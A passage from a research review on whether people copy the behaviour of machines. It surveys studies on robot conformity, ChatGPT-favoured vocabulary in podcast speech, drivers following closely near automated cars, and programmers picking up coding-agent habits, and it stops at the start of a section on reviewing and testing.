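An Asch test measures whether people will say something they can see is false in order to fit in. A coding agent or a passing car puts little pressure on people to fit in. A driver who follows the car ahead more closely because nearby automated cars do so may be treating their behaviour as information about what is safe. Adults who ignore a robot's answer about a line could likewise still copy a machine that seems better informed than they are. Brandstetter's robots failed to sway adults even when the lines were hard to judge, but people have no particular reason to think that a small robot can judge lines better than they can.

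Reluctance to copy machines may also weaken as machines become common. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026), people and language-model agents communicated in pairs over 40 rounds as their groups settled on a shared description. People were less willing to copy a partner they thought was an AI, but the difference shrank in groups with many agents. And people cannot discount a machine they mistake for a person. Someone who copies a successful trader online, for example, may be copying an algorithm.

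### Awards from bots on Reddit

Oda and colleagues ran their field experiment on Reddit, among people who were using the site as usual and did not know about the study. The researchers made 2,442 observations, each starting from a post or comment that they randomly assigned to one of nine conditions. In one condition, they did nothing. In the other eight, an account that either looked human or introduced itself as a bot gave the writer an award for clear logic, emotional tone, moral integrity, or winning a lottery.

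The awards did not make people more active and had little effect on how they wrote. People whom the accounts had praised for their logic did not become detectably more analytical, and people praised for their empathy did not use more emotional language, though only 545 users wrote enough for this comparison. In the 12 hours after receiving a lottery award from a bot, users wrote fewer and shorter contributions than users who had received nothing. This difference may be due to chance, because the researchers compared many groups and did not correct for the number of comparisons.

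This is a well-controlled test of whether praise from a bot encourages people. It does not test imitation, because the researchers did not measure whether recipients began to give awards to others. It also provides little evidence on whether people would copy a machine they saw driving or programming.

### Words people pick up from ChatGPT

Speech is better evidence of copying in everyday life than writing is, because a writer can paste in a chatbot's words without adopting them, which is hard to do in unscripted conversation. Yakura and colleagues collected about 1.4 million podcast episodes from 2017 to 2026 and trained a classifier to pick out spontaneous talk, which left 824,634 episodes, or 737,083 hours. To find the words ChatGPT uses unusually often, they had its models polish texts that people had written before its release, then compared the vocabulary of the two versions.

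For each favoured word, they then estimated how often people would have said it if ChatGPT had never come out. Their method, known as synthetic control, works as follows for "delve":

1. Find 100 words that ChatGPT neither favours nor avoids, and whose use followed a similar path to "delve" in the six years before the release. Leave out close synonyms, because ChatGPT may have affected those too.
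2. Combine these words in whatever proportions best reproduce the path of "delve" before the release.
3. Follow the same combination after the release. The gap between it and the actual use of "delve" is the estimated effect.
4. Repeat the procedure for each of the 100 words, to see how often such a gap appears by chance.

Of the 100 words, "delve" departed most sharply from its estimate. Its use rose most in science and technology podcasts, by 44%, followed by about 32% in education and 31% in business, but it fell slightly in sports. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common after its release, and "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" remained more common after the use of "delve" had declined.

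ChatGPT learned its vocabulary from people, so it might just have picked up words that were already becoming popular. To check, the researchers reran the analysis as if ChatGPT had been released on various earlier dates, and found no comparable change.

A smaller study found a weaker and less consistent effect. Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025), in *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, compared 22.1 million words of science and technology podcasts from before and after 2022. Use of the 20 AI-associated words they could track rose by a weighted average of about 23%, against about 3% for their synonyms. Six of the 20 became less common, including "crucial" and "realm". "Delve" rose from roughly 30 uses to roughly 50, an increase too small to be statistically significant on its own. Lex Fridman's long-form interview show supplied about a fifth of the words in the earlier period and nearly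 a third in the later one, so some of the change may come from a change in who was speaking. Anderson and colleagues leave open whether AI caused the shift.

*AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) reports a similar rise in news writing in most of the languages it covers, but no such rise in comparison words. Some of the journalists may have used AI to write or edit their articles, so this is weaker evidence that people themselves have adopted the words.

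One finding that matters for risky conduct is that people can copy a machine without realising it. In Yakura and colleagues' picture game, only 15 of the 496 participants noticed anything about the chatbot's choice of words, and people who don't know that they are copying can't ask whether it is wise. The effect was about as large as those reported for conversations between people, so being a machine did not seem to weaken the chatbot's influence. Copying also didn't require an advantage like the one in the network game, since people could already say "delve" before ChatGPT and earned no points for saying it.

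But saying "delve" is effortless and safe, so people had none of the reasons, such as fear or a previous accident, that might stop them from copying a dangerous act. Vocabulary is probably a better guide to habits, such as keeping a certain distance from the car ahead, than to deliberate choices, such as deleting a folder. The picture game also tested people only a few minutes after the chatbot had gone, which is a short time for judging whether a habit lasts.

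The decline of "delve" may not extend to behavior either, because some speakers may have dropped the word to avoid sounding like a chatbot. Drivers who follow too closely don't face that embarrassment, so it is unlikely to break their habit.

### When copying is likely

None of these studies shows how often people copy acts that are safe only for a machine, but together they suggest where to expect such copying.

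People are more likely to copy an act if they can see it and reproduce it with what they already have. They can copy a short gap between cars or a skipped test, but not a hundred exact moves in a row. They are also more likely to copy an act if its benefit is visible and quick. They will probably give it up if the harm comes as quickly as the benefit, but if the harm is rare, delayed or borne by someone else, they may keep the habit and pass it on, and people who copy whoever gets good results will help it spread.

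How people regard the machine also matters. Adults have often resisted robots that were plainly wrong about something the adults could judge for themselves. They are less able to resist when they believe the machine knows better, take it for a person, or don't notice that they are picking up its behaviour. Children seem easier to influence, although the evidence comes mainly from one small experiment with lines on a screen.

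By these standards, people are likely to copy an AI's habit of giving short answers that hide the work behind them. The habit is easy to imitate, saves time at once, and comes from a system that many people believe knows more than they do, and any mistake may not be noticed for weeks. Following closely on a motorway is also easy to copy and seems to save time, but fear discourages people from doing it.

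## Driving: do people follow automated cars too closely?

In most simulator experiments on the subject, people followed the vehicle ahead more closely when automated vehicles were around them, or when they had just ridden in one. Imitation is only one possible reason. Drivers may also feel comfortable following an automated car closely because it changes speed smoothly, or they may take advantage of it because they expect it to give way.

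These explanations lead to different predictions. If drivers copy the gaps they see, automated cars that keep long gaps should lead people to keep longer ones. If comfort is the cause, the same cars should lead people to follow more closely. To exploit an automated car's caution, drivers usually have to recognise that the car is automated, and they should mostly do it by pushing in front, where that caution is useful to them.

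### Beside a platoon

The platoon experiments are the best evidence for imitation, because the drivers were following a separate car while the platoon travelled beside them. A driver might follow an automated car closely because it brakes gently, but the platoon's braking did not affect the car in front of these drivers. In the 2014 experiment by Gouy and colleagues, drivers still kept shorter average and minimum headways when the platoon beside them had shorter gaps.

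This comparison does not show which platoon influenced the drivers. The short gaps may have led them to follow more closely than usual, or the long gaps may have led them to keep more distance. Either would be imitation, but the second would mean that a platoon could also lead people to drive more safely.

In an experiment the year before, Gouy and colleagues had 42 people follow a car beside a platoon with gaps of 0.3 seconds, beside one with gaps of 1.0 second, and with no platoon. After each drive, they measured which headways felt safe to the driver. These stayed about the same from drive to drive, but the headways people kept while driving changed. The platoon had apparently led people to keep a smaller safety margin without changing their idea of what was safe. One would expect this if they were going along with the traffic around them, and it may be why the effect in the 2014 experiment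 ended with the drive.

People may take more risks in a simulator, where a crash can't hurt them, but the difference may be small for headway. *Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison that found no significant difference between the headways people chose in a simulator and on the road.

Automated vehicles in a neighbouring lane may also have only a slight influence on how closely people follow. Reddy, Hoogendoorn and Farah (2026), in *Calibration of car-following models of human driven vehicles interacting with automated vehicles*, review a simulator experiment with a lane reserved for automated vehicles. Drivers in the lane next to it kept headways 0.058 seconds shorter than drivers in a lane farther away. At 100 km/h that is about 1.6 metres, which would matter only to a driver with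 almost no margin left.

### As automated cars fill the road

Few drivers will spend long beside a platoon, but many may end up surrounded by automated cars. *Social contagion when driving among automated vehicles* (De Zwart, Kamphuis and Cleij, 2022) reports a study at the Dutch road-safety institute SWOV in which people drove the same simulated route three times, with none, half or all of the other cars automated. The automated cars kept a headway of 0.5 seconds and reacted in 0.1 seconds, while the simulated human drivers kept a headway of 1.1 seconds and reacted in 0.8 seconds. Participants couldn't tell from a car's appearance whether it was automated.

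The table gives the results for stretches of steady driving, as Reddy and colleagues report them.

| Share of automated cars | Participants' median headway | Median difference in speed from the car ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.09 s | 1.31 m/s |
| 50% | 1.70 s | 0.76 m/s |
| 100% | 1.35 s | 0.23 m/s |

For a driver who takes 1.3 seconds to react, the fall in headway from 2.09 to 1.35 seconds reduces the margin over their reaction time from 0.79 to 0.05 seconds.

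De Zwart and colleagues interpret this as social contagion. Participants could not tell the cars apart, so trust in automation can't explain it, but comfort might. When all the other cars were automated, the one directly ahead kept a steadier speed. Participants matched its speed much more closely (last column of the table), which would make a short gap feel less dangerous. The experiment was also small, because 15 of the 32 people recruited felt too sick to finish.

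Participants also changed how they left traffic lights. The automated cars moved off 0.1 seconds after the light turned green, compared with 1.6 seconds for the simulated human drivers. People waiting next to automated cars pressed the accelerator sooner and reached their maximum acceleration faster. They may have started sooner because the neighbouring car's almost instant movement signalled that the light had changed, rather than because they were imitating it. The harder acceleration is more like imitation, since a driver who has noticed the green light doesn't need to match the next car's pace. It is also more worrying, because research that De Zwart and colleagues cite links aggressive acceleration to crashes.

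### After drivers take back control

*Do drivers change their manual car-following behaviour after automated car-following?* (Louw, Goncalves and colleagues, 2020) tested whether the following distance people experience in an automated car affects how they drive afterwards. The study analysed data from 28 people in a driving simulator at the University of Leeds. Each person first followed a car manually on an urban road. The simulated vehicle then drove itself for about five minutes at a time, staying either 0.5 or 1.5 seconds behind the car ahead, and the person took over again after each period.

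Average headway was 3.78 seconds in the first manual drive and 2.7 seconds in the manual drives that followed automation. Some of this difference may come from practice, because the baseline drive always came first and no group drove manually throughout. In Reddy and colleagues' own simulator experiment, people stopped about 2.5 metres closer to the car ahead in their second and fourth drives than in their first, which the researchers attribute to growing familiarity with the simulator.

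The comparison between the two automated headways is more reliable, because each person experienced both and the order varied. Compared with the first drive, headways were 1.25 seconds shorter after the 0.5-second setting and 0.9 seconds shorter after the 1.5-second setting. The length of the automated gap can therefore explain the difference of 0.35 seconds. Some of the remaining 0.9 seconds may also be carry-over, since even the longer setting was much closer than people had chosen themselves.

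Louw and colleagues also cite earlier experiments with similar results, one of which did include a group who drove manually throughout. The other participants rode in an automated convoy with 0.3-second gaps. Their average headway fell from 2.7 seconds before the ride to 2.1 seconds afterwards, and a few people went as low as 0.5 seconds. The manual group showed no fall, although the researchers tested it later and at a different university. Headways returned to their earlier level after about 10 km, or roughly six minutes at 100 km/h. Carry-over therefore appears to be real but brief after a single short ride.

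It is less clear that these drivers were imitating the car. In Louw and colleagues' experiment, half the participants could watch the road during the automated drives, while the rest played a game on a touchscreen. Both groups shortened their headways by about the same amount. After the drives at 0.5 seconds, 84% disagreed that the car had kept a safe distance, and 92% denied having kept the same distance themselves. Since people moved closer even though they disapproved of the gap and barely looked at it, they had probably got used to it, much as town speeds feel slow to someone who has just left a motorway. This would still be behavioural contagion, but telling drivers that the car's gap is unsafe for them might not help much, because they already believe it.

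Louw and colleagues recommend that automated cars keep longer headways. The 0.35-second difference supports that advice for the person inside the car, but the effect on other drivers may be quite different.

### Cautious cars also draw people closer

Saljoqi, Orsini and Rossi (2026) compared aggressive and cautious automated cars in a highway simulator experiment with 160 drivers. The table shows how much the drivers' average headway fell compared with traffic that had no automated cars.

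| Share of automated cars | Fall in headway among aggressive cars | Fall in headway among cautious cars |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 11.1% | 9.9% |
| 50% | 8.6% | 16.6% |
| 75% | 13.2% | 17.3% |

*Emerging Behavioral Adaptation of Human-Driven Vehicles in Interactions with Automated Vehicles* (Saljoqi, Ceccato and colleagues, 2025) describes a traffic simulation based on data from 160 drivers. The simulation gives aggressive automated cars a headway of 1 second and cautious ones 3 seconds. Real drivers on an Italian highway averaged 1.33 seconds. People moved closer among the cautious cars, although copying those cars would have meant dropping back. At the two higher shares of automated cars, they did so more than among aggressive cars.

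Imitation could still have been at work underneath a stronger effect. Suppose that comfort shortens headways by the same percentage, *c*, among both kinds of car, and that imitation shortens them by a further *m* among aggressive cars and lengthens them by *m* among cautious ones. Then

fall among aggressive cars = *c* + *m*,
fall among cautious cars = *c* − *m*,

so *m* is half the difference between the two columns. That gives 0.6 percentage points when a quarter of the cars are automated, but −4.0 points at one half and about −2.1 points at three quarters. A negative value would mean that people did the opposite of what they saw. The only way to keep imitation in the explanation is to assume that cautious cars are considerably more comfortable to drive among. They may well be, since Saljoqi and colleagues found that perceived stress and comfort accounted for part of the effect on headway.

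Other experiments with cautious automated cars had conflicting results. In one by Stange and colleagues, which Saljoqi and colleagues review, automated cars kept headways of at least 2.75 seconds, while simulated human drivers kept at least 1.2. People again shortened their headways as the share of automated cars grew, and they also slowed down. Aramrattana, Fu and Selpi (2022) also tested automated cars that generally kept longer gaps than human drivers. On the main highway, people's average headway rose from 3 to 3.5 seconds, as we would expect if they were imitating the automated cars. But when people joined the highway from a ramp, their average headway fell from 2.3 to 1.3 seconds, perhaps because the traffic there was more congested.

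Headways can also lengthen without any driver changing their habits, as Chen and colleagues found with automated trucks. In their experiment, 63 people wearing virtual-reality headsets drove on a motorway where automated trucks made up between 20% and 80% of the other vehicles. The proportion of time people spent following at less than 1.5 seconds fell from 28.5% at the lowest share of trucks to 18.1% at the highest. Where the trucks had their own lane, their target gap from one another was 3 seconds, so the fall could easily be mistaken for people learning caution from them.

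People left longer gaps behind trucks than behind cars, and neither gap changed as the share of trucks rose. But with more trucks on the road, people spent 48% of their following time behind one, up from 8%. If they followed at less than 1.5 seconds for about 31% of their time behind cars and 5% of their time behind trucks, that shift alone would produce the whole fall in close following. In a study that records only the average gap, a change in traffic can therefore look like imitation, whether the average rises or falls.

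### When the car ahead is steadier

A smoother leader can shorten the gap in a similar way. Traffic engineers often describe how people follow one another with a formula called the Intelligent Driver Model, which both Chen and colleagues and Reddy and colleagues fitted to their drivers. In this model, a driver who is gaining on the car ahead wants to keep a distance of

*s*\* = *s*₀ + *vT* + *v*Δ*v* / (2√(*ab*)).

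Here *s*₀ is the gap the driver leaves when stationary, *v* is the driver's speed, *T* is the time gap the driver prefers, and Δ*v* is how fast the driver is gaining on the car ahead. The driver's maximum acceleration is *a*, and comfortable braking is *b*.

With *s*₀ = 2 metres, *T* = 1.5 seconds, *a* = 1 m/s² and *b* = 2.25 m/s², a driver travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h) wants a gap of 2 + 37.5 = 39.5 metres, or about 1.6 seconds, behind a car moving at the same speed. When the car ahead slows and the driver gains on it at 1 m/s, the last term adds 8.3 metres, and the desired gap becomes about 1.9 seconds. The driver will gain less often on a car whose speed varies less, so the average gap behind it will be shorter even though the driver's preferences, *s*₀ and *T*, are the same.

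Data from real roads suggest that people follow automated cars more closely. *Beyond behavioural change* used records from Lyft's automated cars to test three explanations for shorter headways other than a change in how people drive, and found that all three contributed. It also found that uniform, stable driving matters for reliably shorter headways. *Analysis of the impact of automated vehicle on the car-following behavior*, by Lu, Tan and Zhang, studied drivers behind Waymo's cars. It found that people followed in the same underlying pattern as behind human drivers, but more steadily, mainly because the Waymo cars' speed varied less. By its measures, following a Waymo car was no more or less safe than following a human driver.

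Steadier driving is the best candidate for a good habit that people might pick up from automated cars. In a field test that Reddy and colleagues review, people followed a car that reproduced the speed pattern of either an automated car or a human driver, and they couldn't tell which. Their speed was about 19% less volatile, and their acceleration about 24% less volatile, when they followed the automated pattern than when they followed the human one. In Saljoqi and colleagues' experiment, variation in relative speed fell by 4.5% to 6.2% as the share of automated cars rose, and it made no difference whether those cars were cautious or aggressive.

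"Habit" may be too strong a word, though. Someone who follows a steady car has to drive steadily to stay behind it, and none of these results shows that people kept driving more steadily once they were behind an ordinary car. Steadiness may also not spread at every speed. In Wen and colleagues' analysis of Waymo data, which Reddy and colleagues also review, drivers behind automated cars varied their speed more than usual in slow traffic and less than usual in fast traffic.

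Steadier driving also does little to help a driver in an emergency. Wen and colleagues found that drivers kept an average headway of 2.23 seconds behind automated cars and 2.38 seconds behind human drivers. At 50 km/h, that difference leaves a driver about two metres less room to stop if the car ahead brakes hard. Smooth traffic makes hard braking less frequent, so drivers also get fewer reminders of why they need the space.

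### Recognising an automated car

If people copy how a car drives, its appearance should matter less than its behaviour. Reddy and colleagues varied appearance and behaviour separately in an experiment with 47 drivers. Some vehicles looked automated and drove that way, keeping constant headways and strictly obeying the speed limit. Others looked ordinary and drove like people, and the rest combined the appearance of one type with the behaviour of the other. Participants met these vehicles at ramps and junctions, then followed one in slow traffic on a single-lane road.

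People stopped about 1.5 metres closer to the car ahead when it looked automated, but its earlier driving style made no significant difference. People who trusted automated cars more also tended to stop even closer to one that looked automated. Both results fit trust better than imitation as an explanation, but they are weak evidence about tailgating, because neither appearance nor driving style significantly affected the time gap people preferred while moving. The test of driving style was also indirect, because all the lead cars moved the same way in the part of the route that the researchers analysed. Any effect had to come from what participants remembered of the earlier junctions.

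Trust had the same effect in moving traffic, according to a field test that Reddy and colleagues cite. Drivers who trusted automated cars followed more closely when they could recognise the car ahead as automated, while sceptics kept further back. Neither group changed its following distance when the same kind of car was not recognisable.

People who recognise an automated car may also exploit it. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (2026) describes a field experiment by Soni and colleagues in which drivers accepted smaller gaps in front of an automated car than in front of a human-driven one, and followed the automated car more closely. Soni and colleagues attributed this to people exploiting the car's defensive driving. The paper also cites Millard-Ball's argument that if a car always yields, the best choice for everyone around it is to take the gap.

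Suppose, as an invented example, that cutting in saves a driver 5 seconds if the other car yields, and delays the driver by 60 seconds if it doesn't, because both have to stop and work out who goes first. If the other car yields with probability *p*, the driver expects to gain 5*p* − 60(1 − *p*) seconds, so cutting in saves time on average only when *p* is above about 92%. Few human drivers are that predictable, but cutting in front of a car that always yields saves time every time.

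Exploitation explains small gaps in front of an automated car better than small gaps behind it. A driver who cuts in gets ahead because the automated car gives way, but tailgating a cautious car saves no time unless it moves aside. People who follow an automated car closely are more likely to be relying on it to behave predictably.

### A labelled car on Maryland highways

Nearly all the experiments on imitation took place in simulators, so a test on public roads is valuable. Jenness, Benedick and colleagues ran one for the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, published as *Conventional Vehicle Driver and Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Interactions* (2026). In 2019 they drove a Cadillac around a loop of Maryland highways and recorded what other drivers did. They tested three appearances for the car and two driving styles, making eight trips with each of the six combinations.

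The car looked ordinary on some trips, and on others it had "self-driving" written on it, an equipment pod on the roof, and an illuminated sign that read either "Automation ON" or "Automation OFF". A person always sat at the wheel. In the automated style, a driver-assistance system steered and kept to the speed limit while the driver kept both hands out of sight. In the manual style, the driver kept both hands visible, varied the speed slightly and went up to 5 mph over the limit.

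Nearly 30% of passing drivers looked at the labelled car for more than two seconds, compared with 3% when it looked ordinary, and the occupants of 28 vehicles appeared to take photographs. Long glances away from the road are dangerous, so labels create a risk even if nobody drives differently because of them.

The researchers counted a driver as tailgating if they stayed less than a second behind the car for at least 20 seconds. About 12% of drivers behind the labelled car did so, compared with 11% behind the ordinary-looking one. Of the vehicles that moved into the lane ahead of the labelled car, 13% cut in less than 0.6 seconds in front of it, compared with 12% for the ordinary-looking car. Neither difference was statistically significant, and driving style made no significant difference either.

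In one comparison, drivers tailgated the labelled car less often when the sign read "Automation ON" (10%) than when it read "Automation OFF" (14%). This suggests that some people read the sign and kept away from a computer driver rather than exploiting it. But the researchers made many comparisons, and a test across all six combinations found no significant difference in tailgating, so this difference may be due to chance.

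The experiment tests the effect of labels well, but it is a poor test of imitation because the researchers measured how people behaved towards the car, not whether people began to drive like it. To detect copying, they would have needed to vary the gap that the Cadillac left to the vehicle in front, then check whether drivers who had watched it changed their own following distances. Most passing drivers were alongside for only a few seconds, which is little time to pick up a habit. Most had probably never encountered a self-driving car before, and people who see one every day may stop staring at it and learn how far they can take advantage of it.

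### What is at stake in changing the cars

The evidence for imitation is strongest where automated vehicles keep gaps too short for a person to keep safely, as in platoons and the simulated cars at SWOV. Most automated cars on the road today don't follow that closely. *Autonomous Vehicle's Impact on Traffic* (Hu, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) found that Waymo's cars followed other traffic much more safely than human drivers did, according to measures of how close vehicles come to a collision. If people imitated those cars, they would follow more safely too. Instead, people leave slightly less room behind these cars, which suggests that they feel more comfortable there or are responding to the car's steady driving.

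Lengthening the gaps in a platoon would probably make nearby drivers leave more space. But making an already cautious car more cautious might lead them to leave less, as seems to have happened in Saljoqi and colleagues' experiment, even if it helps the car's own occupants keep a safer distance when they next drive themselves.

A change that made automated cars less safe could do a lot of harm, since Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in the IIHS comparison. An earlier study, described in Scimex's *Self-driving cars are better drivers than we are, mostly*, also found that automated vehicles had fewer accidents in most situations, but not all.

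Some rough arithmetic shows how much harm to other drivers it would take to cancel this benefit. Let *H* be the number of crashes that human drivers have per million miles. A million miles driven by Waymo's cars instead of people then avoids 0.68*H* crashes. Suppose that each automated mile affects *k* miles of human driving nearby, and raises the crash rate on those miles by a fraction *x*. The extra crashes are *kxH*, so the benefit disappears when

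*x* = 0.68 / *k*.

The crash rate on the affected human miles would have to rise by 6.8% if each automated mile affects ten of them, or by 0.7% if it affects a hundred. So a small influence on each driver could matter if enough drivers are exposed to it, but experiments so far have measured only shorter gaps between cars, not crashes caused by imitation.

The same arithmetic applies to a remedy. If a change in how the automated cars drive raised their crash rate from 32% to 40% of the human rate, it would add 0.08*H* crashes per million automated miles. With ten affected human miles for each automated one, the change would have to reduce the crash rate on those human miles by more than 0.8% to prevent more crashes than it added.

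Some of the harm from close following falls on the automated cars themselves. In a study that Reddy and colleagues cite, the most common collision between an automated and a human-driven car was a person running into the back of an automated car that had stopped. The explanation given was that the automated car had braked suddenly, for example for a pedestrian, and the driver behind noticed too late. A driver who feels comfortable close behind a smooth, predictable car has little time to react when it brakes unexpectedly, whether or not the driver is imitating it.

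## Coding: what programmers may pick up from AI agents

Programmers see AI behaviour more closely than drivers do. A coding agent typically takes a description of a problem, edits the project's code, runs its tests and opens a pull request, as *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) describes. A pull request is a proposed change that someone has to approve before it merges into the main code. That person may spend hours a day reading the agent's work.

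Agents are taking on longer jobs. The evaluation group METR tracks this with the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that, in METR's original figures, the time horizon of the best models doubled every four months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) extends METR's measurements to tasks that would take people far longer.

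### Habits that suit an agent better than a person

An agent can do a lot of work between checks. By definition, it fails half of the tasks at its time horizon, but a failure matters little if it can quickly try again. A person who works for three days without checking anything and then fails has lost three days. The agent's way of working also depends on a reliable check at the end. According to Newsroom America, models remain weaker at tasks that call for judgement, and METR's staff found no use for any of the evaluations that models designed for them.

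Agents may make large changes less often than people suppose. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) compared 31,268 pull requests from agents with 6,135 from people and found that the agents' changes were typically smaller. Projects still merged a smaller share of the agents' pull requests, 76.8% compared with 82.8%. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites an analysis in which larger changes were less likely to be merged, whichever agent wrote them. Programmers who see reviewers reject an agent's large changes have some reason not to make such changes themselves.

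Agents also tend to write new code where they could reuse existing code. *More Code, Less Reuse* (2026) found that agents duplicated the function of existing code more than human developers did, yet reviewers responded less negatively to the agents' pull requests. Duplication becomes a problem when one copy has a bug, because the others probably need the same fix. An agent can search the whole project for them in seconds, whereas a person may not remember that they exist. Rewriting a function without understanding it carries a similar risk. A strange-looking line may be the fix for a bug that someone found years ago, and a person without a test for that bug may delete the line and never notice that the bug is back.

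An agent's ability to repair its code helps only if someone asks it to. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites a study of agent-introduced problems that automatic code scanners could detect, which found that 22.7% were still in the latest version of the projects. Some of what looks like an ability gap may therefore be a risk the agent's users already face.

When an agent has broad permissions, safety depends on where it runs. An agent that can run any command does little damage in a disposable copy of a project that holds no passwords and has no connection to live data. A developer who gets used to working that way may then give a script the same permissions on a machine connected to the company's customer records. Without that isolation, the script is dangerous, as an agent would be.

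Heavy commenting is a milder case. An agent can comment on almost every line because it can rewrite the comments whenever the code changes. A programmer who comments as heavily will probably let some comments go out of date, and those may mislead the next reader.

### A large change in a project with thin tests

Suppose a developer has watched an agent write 1,000-line changes and merge each one as soon as the tests pass. She then writes and merges a change of that size the same way in her own project, which has few tests. In this invented example, she and the agent both average one fault per 500 lines, so each change starts with an average of two. The tests in the agent's project catch 95% of faults and hers catch 30%, and both of them fix whatever the tests catch.

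The average number of faults left when the tests pass is 2 × 0.05 = 0.1 for the agent and 2 × 0.7 = 1.4 for the developer. If faults occur independently and at a constant rate, the chance that a change has none left is

- for the agent, e^(−0.1), or about 90%;
- for the developer, e^(−1.4), or about 25%.

Both of them see the same message that all tests have passed, but her change is probably faulty and the agent's is probably not.

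Splitting her work into ten changes of 100 lines would make faults easier to find, though it would not by itself reduce their number, because an average of 0.14 would get through with each change, or 1.4 in all. If a customer reports a failure a month later, she can test the version halfway through the series, then halfway through the part that must contain the fault, and so on, until she finds the responsible change in at most four checks. She then has 100 lines to read instead of 1,000, and may be able to undo that change without losing the rest.

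She needs better tests to let fewer faults through. If she first writes tests that raise the share of faults she catches to 80%, an average of 0.4 remain, and the chance that none remain rises to 67%. She can therefore copy the agent's habit more safely by making small changes and writing tests for the code before she alters it.

### Code style before and after language models

Published code has changed in ways that match what language models write. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *code_transformed*, collected 22,074 code repositories linked to research papers from 2020 to 2025. They also had models solve programming problems, or rewrite solutions that people had submitted before 2020, to see what style the models wrote in. The models tended to use longer names and to join words with underscores, as in "max_length". In the repositories, the share of Python function names with words joined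 by underscores rose from 40.7% in early 2023 to 49.8% in the third quarter of 2025.

Changes in structure are less clear. Xu and colleagues found no clear trend in the complexity of the published code. By their measures, the code became easier to maintain after early 2023 and had fewer estimated bugs. But the bug estimate comes from a formula that counts the symbols in a program, not from observed failures.

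None of this shows that people changed how they write code. Some of the trends began before language models were widely used, and Xu and colleagues did not examine how much of the code models had written. Suppose people still used underscores in 40.7% of function names, while models used them in 90% (an invented figure). Models would then account for the whole rise if they had written only about 18% of the functions.

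*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (Burtch, 2026) examines 61,565 submissions to 285 contests on Kaggle, a site where people compete to build the best predictive model. Many submissions contain a random seed, a number that makes a program's random choices repeatable. Programmers mostly regard the value as unimportant, and many used 42 even before ChatGPT, as a reference to Douglas Adams's novel *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. Among submissions with a seed, the share that used 42 at least once rose from an estimated 42% when ChatGPT came out to 91.9% by May 2026.

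The wording of contestants' code also became more alike, especially in variable names and in routine steps such as loading data. Burtch found no such convergence in how they approached the problem. The result held among people who had competed before ChatGPT, so an influx of new users doesn't explain it. Burtch's explanation is that people tell the model which method they want and delegate the choice of seed and names to it. Submissions with comments that looked AI-written were also more likely to use 42 as the seed, as one would expect if a model had written the line.

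To test whether programmers imitate agents, researchers need code that people certainly wrote themselves. A person's name on a pull request doesn't prove this, because some agents' work is undisclosed. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) analyses these "silent" pull requests separately from disclosed ones. People can also influence agents. Some of the developers in *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026) install shared instructions on every team member's machine so that the agent writes in the team's style. The podcast studies of "delve" largely avoided these problems by using unscripted speech. The nearest equivalent in programming is code that people write under supervision, in an exam or at a contest.

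### The trial on learning a new library

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), the best-known experiment on what programmers retain after using AI, tested how well 52 regular Python users learned Trio, a library for programs that do several things at once. None of them had used Trio before. Each had up to 35 minutes for two tasks: a timer that kept printing while other functions ran, and a program that retrieved records and handled missing ones. Half of them, chosen at random, had a chatbot that could see their code and write a full solution. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz on Trio without AI.

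The group with the chatbot scored 17% lower, a statistically significant difference, and did not finish significantly faster. The gap was largest on questions about debugging. The median participant without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one for those with AI. Shen and Tamkin think people learned by resolving those errors.

The results also varied with how people used the chatbot.

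| Use of the chatbot | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeatedly asked it to fix or check code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

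These groups are tiny and people chose their own approach, so the table can't show that asking questions caused the higher scores. The nine people who typed out the chatbot's code by hand did about as well on the quiz as the nine who pasted it.

The trial offers little evidence about imitation because the quiz tested what people knew about Trio, not how they worked. A chatbot that answers questions also shows fewer habits than an agent that runs tests and merges changes. But the result bears on how much harm imitation could do. Someone who learns a library with AI and ends up worse at debugging has a wider ability gap, so any risky habit they later copy from an agent will do more harm.

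### Working without the agent

*(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) came closer to the right design. The study randomly assigned 54 computer science students to use either an agent that edited their code or a chatbot that supplied only short, generic snippets. The students built a web version of a game like tic-tac-toe, answered questions about their own code, and then extended it. For the extension, everyone had only the snippet chatbot, so they had to write most of the code themselves.

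The students with the agent did better on the first task but understood their code much less. When they extended it, they did little better than the others, even though they started from more accurate code.

Balepur and colleagues measured accuracy and understanding, not whether students had adopted the agent's way of working. They released the students' websites and records of what the agent did, so someone could look for the agent's habits in the lines students added later. But a match would be hard to interpret, because the students were extending code the agent had written, and matching the style of existing code is good practice.

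Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming site, and linked some of them to supervised contests that ban AI. Yao could not observe who used AI, so inferred it from a pattern in users' practice: more problems solved at the first attempt, fewer attempts per problem and fewer quick retries. Among users not linked to the supervised contests, those who showed the pattern more strongly improved more slowly. Among those who joined in the AI era and reached the main university contest, people who shifted more towards the pattern tended to have higher team scores, though this result was only borderline statistically significant. Yao suggests that the qualifying rounds, which also ban AI, select people who used AI to support their practice rather than replace it. We can't tell from scores how people worked, but the code that teams write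 at these contests would be good material for a study of imitation.

### Reviewing and testing

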